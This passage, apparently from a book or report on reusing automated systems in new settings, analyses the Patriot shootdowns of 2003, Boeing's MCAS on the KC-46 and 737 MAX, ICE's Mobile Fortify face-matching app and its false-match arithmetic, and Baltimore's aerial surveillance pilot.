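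In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot was again used mainly against ballistic missiles, and this time it seems to have worked well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed to be Iraqi.

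One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

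Other protections failed at the same time. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the Patriot battery had not received the codes for a simpler, unencrypted version. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

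John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders responded to the first shootdown by keeping launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. The second shootdown happened while this precaution was in place. Electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was available. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the nonexistent missile.

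The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. A largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would make sense in a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, compared with nine enemy missiles, a ratio the board rounded to more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile.

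This is the base-rate problem from the worked example on a much larger scale. If each of roughly 60 batteries had one chance to misjudge each sortie, there were about 2.5 million chances, and an error rate of less than one in a million would account for both shootdowns. Testers would need about three million trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a million. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, so 82% were correct, but one allied aircraft was lost for every four or five missiles engaged.

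Hawley traces the problem to an earlier reuse. An engineer at one of the Patriot's main contractors told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a miss could be catastrophic and there was little chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. Patriot operated lower down, among ordinary air traffic, but its automatic mode still gave operators few chances to influence a decision.

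When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Scuds of 1991 left too little time for people to control each step, so crews switched it on. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came away confident in the system, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and trained them less. It had taken Patriot's record against missiles as a reason to trust the software to identify everything else in the sky.

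The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification equipment and communications. Its members were puzzled that the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises but there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system but is less hopeful about human supervision, because people are bad at staying alert for hours and then intervening within a minute. He reports that the Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

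### MCAS on a tanker and an airliner

The Patriot remained a military system throughout. Boeing first used its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on a military aircraft, then put a version with fewer safeguards on a civilian one.

MCAS moves the horizontal tail to push an aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, gets too high. Boeing developed it for a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner, the KC-46, whose balance shifts as it unloads fuel. Boeing later put a system with the same name into the 737 MAX, an airliner whose larger engines tended to pitch its nose up in some situations.

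The Air Force told Air Force Magazine that the tanker's MCAS compares readings from two sensors and disengages if the pilot moves the stick. The Wall Street Journal's *Before 737 MAX, Boeing's Flight-Control System Included Key Safeguards* reported that the tanker's engineers also deliberately limited the system's power to move the nose. A person familiar with the design told the newspaper, "You don't want the solution to be worse than the initial problem." The 737 MAX version relied on a single sensor and was harder for pilots to override. Quartz wrote that it stayed active even when pilots pulled back on the controls. CNN (2019) reported that Boeing's planned fix would make the airliner's system work more like the tanker's.

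| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX with the planned fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | Two, compared | One | Two |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Enough to reach the tail's limit after a few commands | Reduced |
| If the pilot pulls back | MCAS disengages | MCAS can reset and push again | Fewer nose-down commands |

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. Preliminary reports on both crashes described MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civilian aircraft, later reviewed the design. The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) opens its conclusions with three safety issues: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its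 repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the tail.

Newspaper reporting suggests that Boeing weakened the safeguards in the airliner's version of MCAS gradually, rather than copying the tanker's code and deleting them. According to The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS*, Boeing originally intended the airliner's version for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and it needed two triggers, a high angle of attack and strong G-forces. Engineers later extended it to low speeds, where it had to move the tail further. Because there are no strong G-forces at low speeds, they removed that trigger, which meant a single faulty sensor could set the system off.

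MCAS's operating conditions had therefore changed a second time, within the same aircraft, and the safety assessment did not reflect the change. Gates (2019), a Seattle Times reporter, found that the analysis Boeing gave the FAA understated by a factor of four how far MCAS could move the tail and failed to account for the way the system reset after a pilot responded. The designers saw no need for a second sensor because the hazard assessment classed a failure in normal flight as "major", and one sensor is the norm for that category. This classification was an assumption about how much harm an error would do, and it depended on a version of MCAS much less powerful than the one Boeing built.

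Seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing defended its certification process in a presentation to the FAA, which Gates describes in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*. The Seattle Times reported Boeing's argument that MCAS was not "new and novel" because the 767 tanker already had a similar system. But after the second crash, when reporters asked why the airliner lacked the tanker's two-sensor comparison, Boeing told CNN that the systems differed in architecture, implementation and pilot interface and were "not directly comparable". It also cited the aircraft's different sizes, weight distributions and missions.

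Both statements could be true if the first refers to the general idea and the second to the design. But then the tanker can't have provided much evidence that the airliner's MCAS was safe, because the two systems differed in their sensors and pilot controls. It is also unclear how much weight the precedent had before certification in 2017, because the presentation was a defence made after a crash and doesn't establish what persuaded FAA engineers earlier.

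Documents from the period put more emphasis on a different precedent, the speed trim system of earlier 737s. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, quotes a warning in a Boeing email from June 2013 that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, and a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed. Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new.

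An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA should have treated MCAS as novel because it differed in important ways from the tanker's version. The panel also found that Boeing's information had reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments, which made the implications hard to recognise. It thought that FAA staff would probably have demanded a formal paper on MCAS's unusual use of the tail if they had fully understood how the system worked.

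The two versions also gave pilots different roles. On the tanker, an Air Force procurement chief said, "when the pilot grabs the stick, the pilot is completely in control". Airline pilots did not have that power over MCAS, and in 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from their operating manual, arguing that it worked only far outside normal flight. An internal email two years earlier had rated an MCAS failure as minor if it was announced in the cockpit and major if it was not. Boeing also had a safety argument for keeping training short. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said that making the aircraft similar to the previous 737 would help crews who flew both, according to The Daily Herald. That argument is reasonable for familiar controls but doesn't apply to a system pilots haven't heard of.

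The House committee concluded that Boeing had failed in designing the aircraft and the FAA had failed in overseeing it. Both organisations suggested that certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules needed fixing. The Air Force said that its tanker office had no insight into or oversight of the 737 MAX. Its staff may have known why MCAS needed those safeguards, but they had no formal part in checking the airliner.

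### Untested assumptions and missing safeguards

People relied on an assumed maximum horizontal speed on Ariane 5 and an assumed maximum running time for the Patriot at Dhahran. Each assumption had been true in the old mission, but they did not check it in the new one. Each could have been written in one line. The remedy is to write such assumptions down and test them, as an engineer would have to do in a safety case for reuse.

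The earlier aircraft with MCAS had protections that the 737 MAX lacked. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is an older example of the same problem. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. It reused software from earlier machines but dropped the hardware interlocks that had physically prevented such overdoses, and relied on software instead. Leveson, who investigated the accidents with Clark Turner, found that one of the software errors was also present in the Therac-20, where the hardware had kept it from hurting anyone.

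The Therac-20's good record was therefore partly due to its interlocks, though it seemed to show that its software was safe. Before reusing a program, engineers need to know which of its dangerous errors something else was catching. A list of the old system's safeguards would help, but it may omit some of the most important ones because nobody designed them as safeguards. Ariane 4's slower build-up of speed kept a number within the range its software could handle. A Patriot battery that packed up and moved every few hours would have restarted its clock each time. On the 737 MAX, the G-force condition stopped one bad sensor from activating MCAS, yet a person familiar with the design told the Seattle Times that "the trigger isn't a safeguard".

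The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved both kinds of failure. The Army had trusted the software without testing it in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it had abandoned its original guidance against using the automatic mode. It had good reason to drop that guidance, because people could not manage a ballistic missile engagement step by step. When a safeguard is incompatible with a new mission, somebody has to find a replacement, because restoring the old one won't work.

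### How far learned systems are similar

Learned systems, such as the image classifiers in many data platforms, get their rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Whether anyone can read those rules matters more than whether the system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. People often contrast learned systems with deterministic code, but a trained classifier with fixed settings is usually deterministic too.

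The British inquiry could examine the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and judge them too broad. The Ariane board could find the conversion that failed, reproduce the failure in a simulation and identify the value that was too large. A classifier has no equivalent line of code, and its limits are harder to write down. A specification can require a value to stay below 32,767, but nobody can list every kind of clothing, weather and camera angle that will confuse a person detector. Testers have to sample conditions in the new setting, and they may miss some that matter.

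Redundancy has the same weakness in trained models as in ordinary code. Two copies of one classifier given the same image will make the same mistake, just as Ariane's two units did. Repairs are usually more predictable in ordinary code, because retraining a model can change its answers to cases the repair wasn't meant to affect. But ordinary code can also be repaired badly, as the Patriot's incomplete clock correction shows.

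The lessons about operators probably transfer best. Long hours of monitoring, one minute to decide and training that rewards trust in the system would affect a crew much the same way whether the alarm came from hand-written criteria or a neural network. Hawley complains, in writing about self-driving cars and other new automation, that developers tend to dismiss experience with older systems as irrelevant.

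One advantage of learned systems is that they often degrade gradually. A detector moved from a desert to a street may miss more people and raise more false alarms but still get most images right, whereas Ariane's guidance went from working normally to useless in a fraction of a second. But gradual failure is harder to notice. Ariane's software at least detected an error, while a classifier normally gives an unfamiliar image a label and a score like any other. In the same way, the clock error at Dhahran grew every hour with nothing on the screen to warn the crew.

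## Face recognition from the airport gate to the street

Since 2017, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used a face-matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, to check the identity of people entering and leaving the country. By 2025, immigration officers were also sending it photographs of people they had met on the street. Many of these photographs came through Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which, like CBP, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

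CBP tested the service at airports in some detail, so it is possible to work out which results still apply on the street.

### How the gate check works

Before a flight leaves, the airline sends CBP the passenger manifest. The service finds photographs of those people in government databases, mostly from passports, visas and earlier arrivals. It converts each one into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and the templates form a gallery for that flight. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and an algorithm searches the gallery for a similar enough face. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) calls this one-to-many matching. If CBP has no manifest, the service can instead compare a traveller with the photograph in their passport.

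Almost everything about the airport gate helps the algorithm. The gallery holds a few hundred faces at most, and nearly everyone at the gate should be in it. Passengers stand still, look at the camera and want it to recognise them. US citizens can decline and show their documents instead. If the camera fails, an airline employee compares the passenger with the passport photo, as was done before the cameras arrived.

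CBP also limits the use of match results and photographs. Gambler (2022) told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology* that airlines see only whether there was a match and may not keep the photographs. CBP keeps photographs of US citizens for no more than 12 hours.

### What the airport tests measured

An independent test unit within CBP assessed the departure system in May and June 2019. According to GAO, the service correctly matched 98% of travellers' photographs, against a requirement of 90%. It matched 0.0092% of travellers to somebody else's photograph, against a limit of 0.1%. If the cameras photograph all 300 people on a flight, about six will need a manual check, and a false match will occur about once every 36 such flights.

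The airlines had more trouble taking the photographs. CBP wanted them to photograph 97% of the foreign travellers whom the law covers, but they managed only about 80%. Cameras broke down or had the wrong settings. To save time, gate agents sometimes let families and people in wheelchairs through without a photograph. GAO's staff watched five flights, and on one of them the service could not match about a quarter of the travellers even after repeated attempts. CBP blamed the cameras and lighting at that gate. Staff could still check passports, so these failures did passengers little harm. But poor lighting is likely to be a bigger problem for a phone outdoors than for a fixed camera in an airport terminal.

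CBP later dropped the 97% goal. It had set the goal in 2017, when it thought it might run the cameras itself, but it concluded that it could not make airlines photograph everyone. GAO reports that DHS approved new requirements without the goal in November 2022. CBP did improve its monitoring. In 2020, five analysts were checking two random flights per airport each week, so a badly lit gate could go unnoticed for weeks. CBP has since added automatic performance reports and outage alerts.

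The 2019 test also left out law enforcement. Under the original requirements, the departure system was supposed to help officers act against people who had entered the country illegally or stayed too long. CBP officials decided that other systems did this job, and DHS agreed to exclude it from the test. DHS's director of testing then found that the departure system brought no clear, measurable benefit to officers' work at airports. A system with this result would normally be rated "not operationally effective", but the director created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective", because the system did make departure records more reliable. The strongest evidence for the service therefore concerns record-keeping at airports.

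In January 2025 DHS published newer tests of eight uses of face recognition and face capture. The news site MeriTalk reports that matching in CBP's systems succeeded 98% of the time for people with darker skin and more than 99% for those with lighter skin. At one type of automated arrival portal, it succeeded for 97% of people aged 18 to 30 and more than 99% of people in other age groups. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, had similar results by race. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes the TSA test as a large simulation with more than 1,600 volunteers.

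These gaps are only a few percentage points, but a success rate of 98% means at least twice as many failures as a rate above 99%. The failures do little harm as long as the manual check works. In one prototype, an algorithm that confirms a face is in view before taking the picture succeeded only 88% to 97% of the time, and it did worse for people with darker skin. TSA responded by letting staff take the picture by hand. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* quotes DHS as saying that this adds only two or three seconds.

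These success rates all appear to measure how often the systems recognised people they should have recognised, and do not show how often the same algorithm would confuse someone with a stranger in a much larger gallery.

### Mobile Fortify

In June 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed that ICE officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that let them use CBP's airport face recognition system in the field. CBP had built the app, and 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes an internal document from February 2025 that describes CBP as ICE's "technical service provider".

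An officer points a work phone at someone's face, and ICE's facial recognition app sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, the results of a match can include the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search DHS's main biometric database, IDENT. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, a timeline of the app's history, cites a February 2026 WIRED report that ICE had used the app 100,000 times.

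The matching service is the same, but its setting has changed in almost every respect.

| | Departure gate | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | Passengers on one flight | About 200 million images |
| Photograph | Fixed camera, willing passenger, several attempts | Phone camera, in whatever light and at whatever angle the officer can get |
| Consent | US citizens can choose a document check | No chance to decline |
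| Storage | Up to 12 hours for US citizens | 15 years, including for US citizens |
| If nothing matches | Staff look at the passport | The officer can search by fingerprint |
| If the match is wrong | A false departure record, or an impostor on board | The officer may detain the wrong person |

The last two rows reverse the relative harm of the two errors. At the gate, a miss causes a delay of a few seconds and a false match usually spoils a record. On the street, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. The cost rule from the worked example of one detector in three missions would therefore require much stronger evidence before an officer acts. Neither agency appears to have published the threshold that Mobile Fortify uses or any test of its accuracy on street photographs.

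On the street, officers may also scan people who are not in the gallery. Someone who crossed the border without meeting an official may have no photograph on file, and the same is true of a US-born citizen who has never had a passport. An immigration officer needs to tell these two people apart, but the correct result for both is "no match".

### How many faces are in the gallery?

Published figures for the database range from 200 million to 1.2 billion, but they count different things. ICE's own material about the app gives 200 million as the number of images the app searches. Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance* gives more than 270 million, the number of unique biometric records in IDENT, which include fingerprints as well as faces. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity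 verification capability*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, gives 1.2 billion as the number of face images across DHS databases. That would be about four images for each IDENT record, which is plausible because frequent travellers are photographed many times.

The best figure for a single search is therefore probably 200 million, although it may have grown since the manuals came out. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), an advisory from a legal advocacy group, gives only "hundreds of millions".

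### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

Let $f$ be the probability that the algorithm wrongly matches a photograph to one image of a different person. The probability that it avoids this mistake is $1-f$. If a gallery contains $N$ images of other people and the comparisons are independent, it avoids the mistake every time with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

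$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-f)^N.$$

When $Nf$ is small, this is close to $Nf$, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the risk. The table shows the risk for three values of $f$.

| Images of other people | $f$ = 1 in 10 billion | $f$ = 1 in 1 billion | $f$ = 1 in 3.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.000003% | 0.00003% | 0.0092% |
| 200 million | 2% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 270 million | 3% | 24% | Almost 100% |
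| 1.2 billion | 11% | 70% | Almost 100% |

The first two values are illustrative. The third is a rough estimate from the 2019 airport test. A false-match rate of 0.0092% per traveller, with 300 faces in the gallery, implies about one false match in 3.3 million comparisons. If ICE kept the same threshold and searched 200 million images, each search would produce about 61 false matches on average. The true figure could be higher, because at the gate the passenger's own photograph is normally in the gallery and usually outscores a stranger's. To bring the risk per search back down to 0.0092%, $f$ would have to fall to about one in two trillion.

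Engineers can reduce $f$ by raising the threshold, so that only very similar faces count as a match. But two photographs of the same person can look quite different, particularly if one is blurred or years old, so a higher threshold reduces false matches but also misses more genuine ones. At the gate, the extra misses would do little harm. On the street, after a miss, the officer goes on to a fingerprint search, or someone ICE wanted to find remains unidentified.

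The independence assumption is not quite true. Some people have relatives or many lookalikes in the gallery, while others have very few, and several images may show the same person. Suppose one person in ten has a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average is still 1 in a billion, but with 200 million images the overall risk is about 9%, not the 18% the formula gives. For the tenth of people who can be falsely matched, it is 86%. The formula can therefore overstate the average risk while badly understating the risk for some people.

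A false match also matters less if the person's own photograph is in the gallery and scores higher. For someone who isn't in the gallery, every match is false. At $f$ of one in a billion, about 180 out of 1,000 such people would match at least one stranger. By Bayes' rule, the share of matches that are correct depends on what share of the people officers scan are in the gallery.

### Experiments with poor photographs and larger galleries

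Two recent experiments tested parts of this problem. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) examined how a good algorithm performs on poor photographs. They generated 50,000 artificial faces so that they could degrade each picture by a controlled amount. In each run they searched for 167 faces in a gallery of 167 that contained only 83 of the people sought. They repeated this 256 times while varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution.

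The algorithm missed more matches as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common when images were close to their original quality, probably because blur makes the algorithm rate all pairs of faces as less similar, including pairs of strangers. However, low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many false matches. The highest false-match rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Both kinds of error were more common for women and Black people, and most common for Black women.

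This is fairly good news for a system with a fixed threshold, because a blurred street photograph will more often produce no match than a wrong one. Cuellar and colleagues think that face recognition is a valuable investigative tool if authorities validate and regulate it properly, and that even in poor conditions it remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. But their gallery had about as many faces as a plane has passengers, and Mobile Fortify's is more than a million times larger. The benefit also disappears if somebody lowers the threshold to reduce the extra misses.

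In many wrongful arrests, police searched a large database for a face from security footage and put the best match in a photo lineup, where a witness picked it. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, examined whether a larger database makes it harder for people to reject an innocent person whom the algorithm has wrongly matched.

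The participants were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student learned a man's face by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a short break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time and decided whether any of them showed the same man. In most lineups he was replaced by the stranger whom a face recognition algorithm ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. The other five pictures stayed the same.

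| Lineup | Chose the "suspect" | Chose one of the other five | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real man present | 54.9% (correct) | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Stranger from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Stranger from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Stranger from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the stranger the algorithm had selected only slightly more often than the average filler (about 6% of choices) when the gallery was smallest, but more than twice as often when it was largest. They were also somewhat more confident when they chose someone from the largest-gallery lineups than from the 5,000-image ones, although the difference from the 500-image lineups could have been due to chance.

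The jump at 24,000 needs some caution because those lineups appeared only in a second phase of the experiment, which replaced two of the target faces and took its strangers from a later version of the database. The experiment used only eight target faces, all Black men, and the students had studied them calmly instead of glimpsing them during a crime. Still, the algorithm's similarity scores rose with gallery size, as the arithmetic predicts. A search of a larger gallery finds a closer lookalike, who is also more likely to fool a human reviewer. Argueta and colleagues point out that the number of people in the gallery who share the person's demographic group matters most, so the risk is not the same for everyone.

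In Michigan, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search of 49 million photographs, about 2,000 times the size of the largest gallery in the experiment. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 addresses the risk of such arrests. If police used face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup until they have other evidence against that person.

Neither experiment combined poor photographs with a very large gallery, as Mobile Fortify does.

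### Two wrong names in Oregon

The best-documented error involved a woman detained during an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025. In testimony obtained by 404 Media (*ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*), a CBP official said officers scanned her face with Mobile Fortify and got two different names, both wrong. AI-Radar's *L’app di riconoscimento facciale di ICE identifica erroneamente una donna due volte* adds that she was 45 and appears in court documents as MJMA. Her lawyer argues that the app is unreliable.

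Officers had already detained her, so the app did not cause the arrest, and one case can't establish an error rate. But the app returned two different wrong names for her face, which suggests that at least two strangers in the gallery looked similar enough to her for it to return their names. A threshold too low for so many images would be expected to produce this result, although a poor photograph or an app that always displays its best guess could have the same effect. Because the two names could not both be right, officers at least had a reason to doubt the app. They would have had less reason if it had returned the same wrong name twice.

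This makes ICE's reported view of the app's reliability hard to defend. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* quotes a member of Congress who said ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. The member said an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner. The member also said CBP's developers had never intended or tested the app for such a use.

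The claim about birth certificates is second-hand, and officers may not act that way in practice. If they do, they lose the airport's most useful safeguard, which is that a gate agent who doubts the camera checks the passport and relies on that instead. A birth certificate is weaker evidence because it has no photograph and can be borrowed or forged, but it doesn't fail for the same reasons as a face search. Officers who ignore it are left with the app's answer and, at most, a second biometric search.

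When 404 Media asked about Mobile Fortify in October 2025, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", but CBP confirmed that its agents were using the app.

### Privacy review and local police

CBP published a privacy impact assessment for the airport service, a detailed account of how a system uses personal information and what protects it. The known review of Mobile Fortify is a privacy threshold analysis. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that DHS uses this first step to decide whether a new system needs a full assessment and a public notice. The analysis became public only because 404 Media requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

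According to the document, ICE gives people no opportunity to decline, officers may use the app on anyone regardless of citizenship, and DHS will keep photographs for 15 years even if they match nothing. WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS had approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. If so, DHS loosened its oversight rules at about the same time as the consequences of errors became more serious.

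In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using the app. In November, a coalition of civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), demanded that DHS shut it down and release its privacy analyses.

DHS meanwhile extended the technology to local police. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, CBP launched a second app, Mobile Identify, for state and local officers who have agreements to help enforce immigration law. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Showing only an instruction may protect privacy, because the officer sees less personal data, but it also makes the officer less likely to notice when the name, age or photograph on file does not match the person scanned.

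A separate privacy document, made public in June 2026, describes an "ICE Task Force Module" for local officers that went live in September 2025. Biometric Update thinks the module is probably Mobile Fortify itself, and reported that more than 1,000 agencies could receive it. It was unclear how those agencies would train their officers, whether anyone could audit the searches, or how a person could challenge a wrong match. DHS also wants a single system for searching faces and fingerprints across its agencies, for both identity checks and investigations. WIRED questioned whether this would work, because the agencies' existing records may be incompatible.

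### Court rulings in late 2026

Immigration officers continued to use Mobile Fortify in 2026. In the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write that it was integral to a large operation in Minnesota, which the City of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

Two recent rulings affect the setting in which officers use the app, but neither decides whether the scans are lawful. On 23 October 2026, a federal judge ordered immigration agents in Los Angeles and six surrounding counties not to detain people without reasonable suspicion that they had broken immigration law. The order is preliminary, exempts ports of entry and border checkpoints, and is under appeal (Matthews, 2026, *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*). It covers only stops, and an officer may be able to photograph someone without stopping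 them. But where agents obey it, they will probably scan fewer people at random, which would reduce the number of false matches.

The other case challenged the scans more directly. The State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) listed a "Biometric Scanning Policy" among allegedly unlawful federal practices. On 30 November, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit because the state and city had not shown standing, the legal right to bring it. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that they sued in January, after many of the agents had left Illinois, so any future harm was speculative. They can file again until 1 February. Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, quotes the judge's advice to focus on policies with "active enforcement" at the time of filing. Following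 that advice will be difficult if agents can finish an operation and leave before a city has prepared its case.

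## Battlefield surveillance used for policing: Baltimore and Xinjiang

The cameras that police flew over Baltimore began in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, whereas the face-matching service that immigration officers now use on the street began at airports. The Intercept traces the Baltimore cameras to Gorgon Stare, a project of the late 2000s that gave US Air Force drones a view of a very wide area. In Xinjiang, a region in western China, the police use a data platform supplied by a state-owned military contractor. Both cases involve watching a whole population to find a few dangerous people, but the consequences for someone picked out by mistake differ greatly.

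### How wide-area imaging works

A wide-area camera system covers a large area in low detail. An aircraft circles overhead and photographs the ground once a second, and software stitches the pictures into one large image. Analysts usually start from an event. If a bomb goes off beside a road, they find that spot in the image and step backwards through time to see who stopped there and where they came from, then forwards to see where they went next. Analysts don't need to suspect the bomber in advance, because the system records everyone in view.

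In Baltimore, each image covered about 32 square miles. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University School of Law that audited the programme, found that one pixel represented about 1.45 square feet. A person appeared as one or a few pixels, and a car as 15 to 20. Analysts could sometimes tell a light shirt from a dark one, or see which side of a car someone got into, but they couldn't see a face or a number plate.

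Analysts and detectives used cameras on the ground to identify people who appeared as dots in the aerial images. The aerial images showed exactly when a car passed a street camera or licence plate reader, so a detective could go straight to the right few seconds of footage. In one case, analysts tracked a suspect past a shop's camera, and detectives ran the face from its footage through face recognition software and made an arrest.

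### A secret trial and a public pilot

The Baltimore police first tried the system without telling the public. A contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, had flown about 300 hours over the city that year when Bloomberg revealed the flights in August 2016. The mayor said she had only recently learned of them. The police had turned to the planes to fight rising violent crime, but within a few months, according to The Intercept, they had also used them to watch protests over the death of Freddie Gray, who had broken his neck in a police van, which was a case of function creep. The police stopped the flights after a public outcry. The National Policing Institute (2017) reviewed the trial and thought that such flights might help solve more crimes at lower cost, but called for a more rigorous evaluation.

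The police announced the next attempt in advance. NAACP LDF (2020), a civil rights law organisation, objected that the company had no record of reducing crime. The city's Board of Estimates nevertheless approved a six-month pilot, and flights ran from 1 May to 31 October 2020. A private foundation, Arnold Ventures, agreed to pay the $3.7 million cost.

Judge Richard Bennett described the programme's terms in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2020), the first ruling in a lawsuit against it. Three planes would each fly at least 40 hours a week, giving about 12 hours of coverage a day. Analysts could work only on murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings. The contract allowed live tracking only in emergencies and at the police commissioner's written request. Between 15 and 25 analysts would work in shifts and give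 detectives a first briefing within 18 hours.

The programme departed from this plan in several ways, according to the Policing Project and RAND, a research organisation that studied the pilot's effect on crime-solving.

| | What the city or company promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Three | One at first, and a second after nearly two months |
| Area | About 90% of the city | In the first five months, 99% of flights were over East and West Baltimore |
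| Where tracking starts | The scene of a serious crime | Sometimes elsewhere, such as the home of a suspect's mother |
| Longest tracking | 12 hours | Three days, with gaps |
| Images not needed for a case | Deleted after 45 days | Mostly kept until a mass deletion in January 2021 |

The police changed where tracking could start through what they called "Supplemental Requests", which their lawyers approved after the pilot had begun. These let analysts help even when the planes had not recorded the crime, for example because it happened at night. In one case, analysts watched the mother's home over two days and followed people who came and went. In another, they followed a car over three days and listed 11 places where it stopped.

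These requests still concerned crimes on the approved list, and the police turned down a proposal to use the planes to find people with outstanding warrants. The Policing Project nevertheless saw a serious loss of oversight. If a track starts at a crime scene, anyone can later check that a crime happened there at that time, but an auditor has nothing similar to check against when a detective chooses the house and the hours.

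The images stayed on file partly because the company's software could not reliably save only part of an image. If one case needed a few minutes of footage, the company kept the whole day's images of the whole area, and detectives could then use them in other cases. The company had advertised the planes as a tool for defence lawyers and for investigating police misconduct, but the Policing Project found no sign of either use during the pilot.

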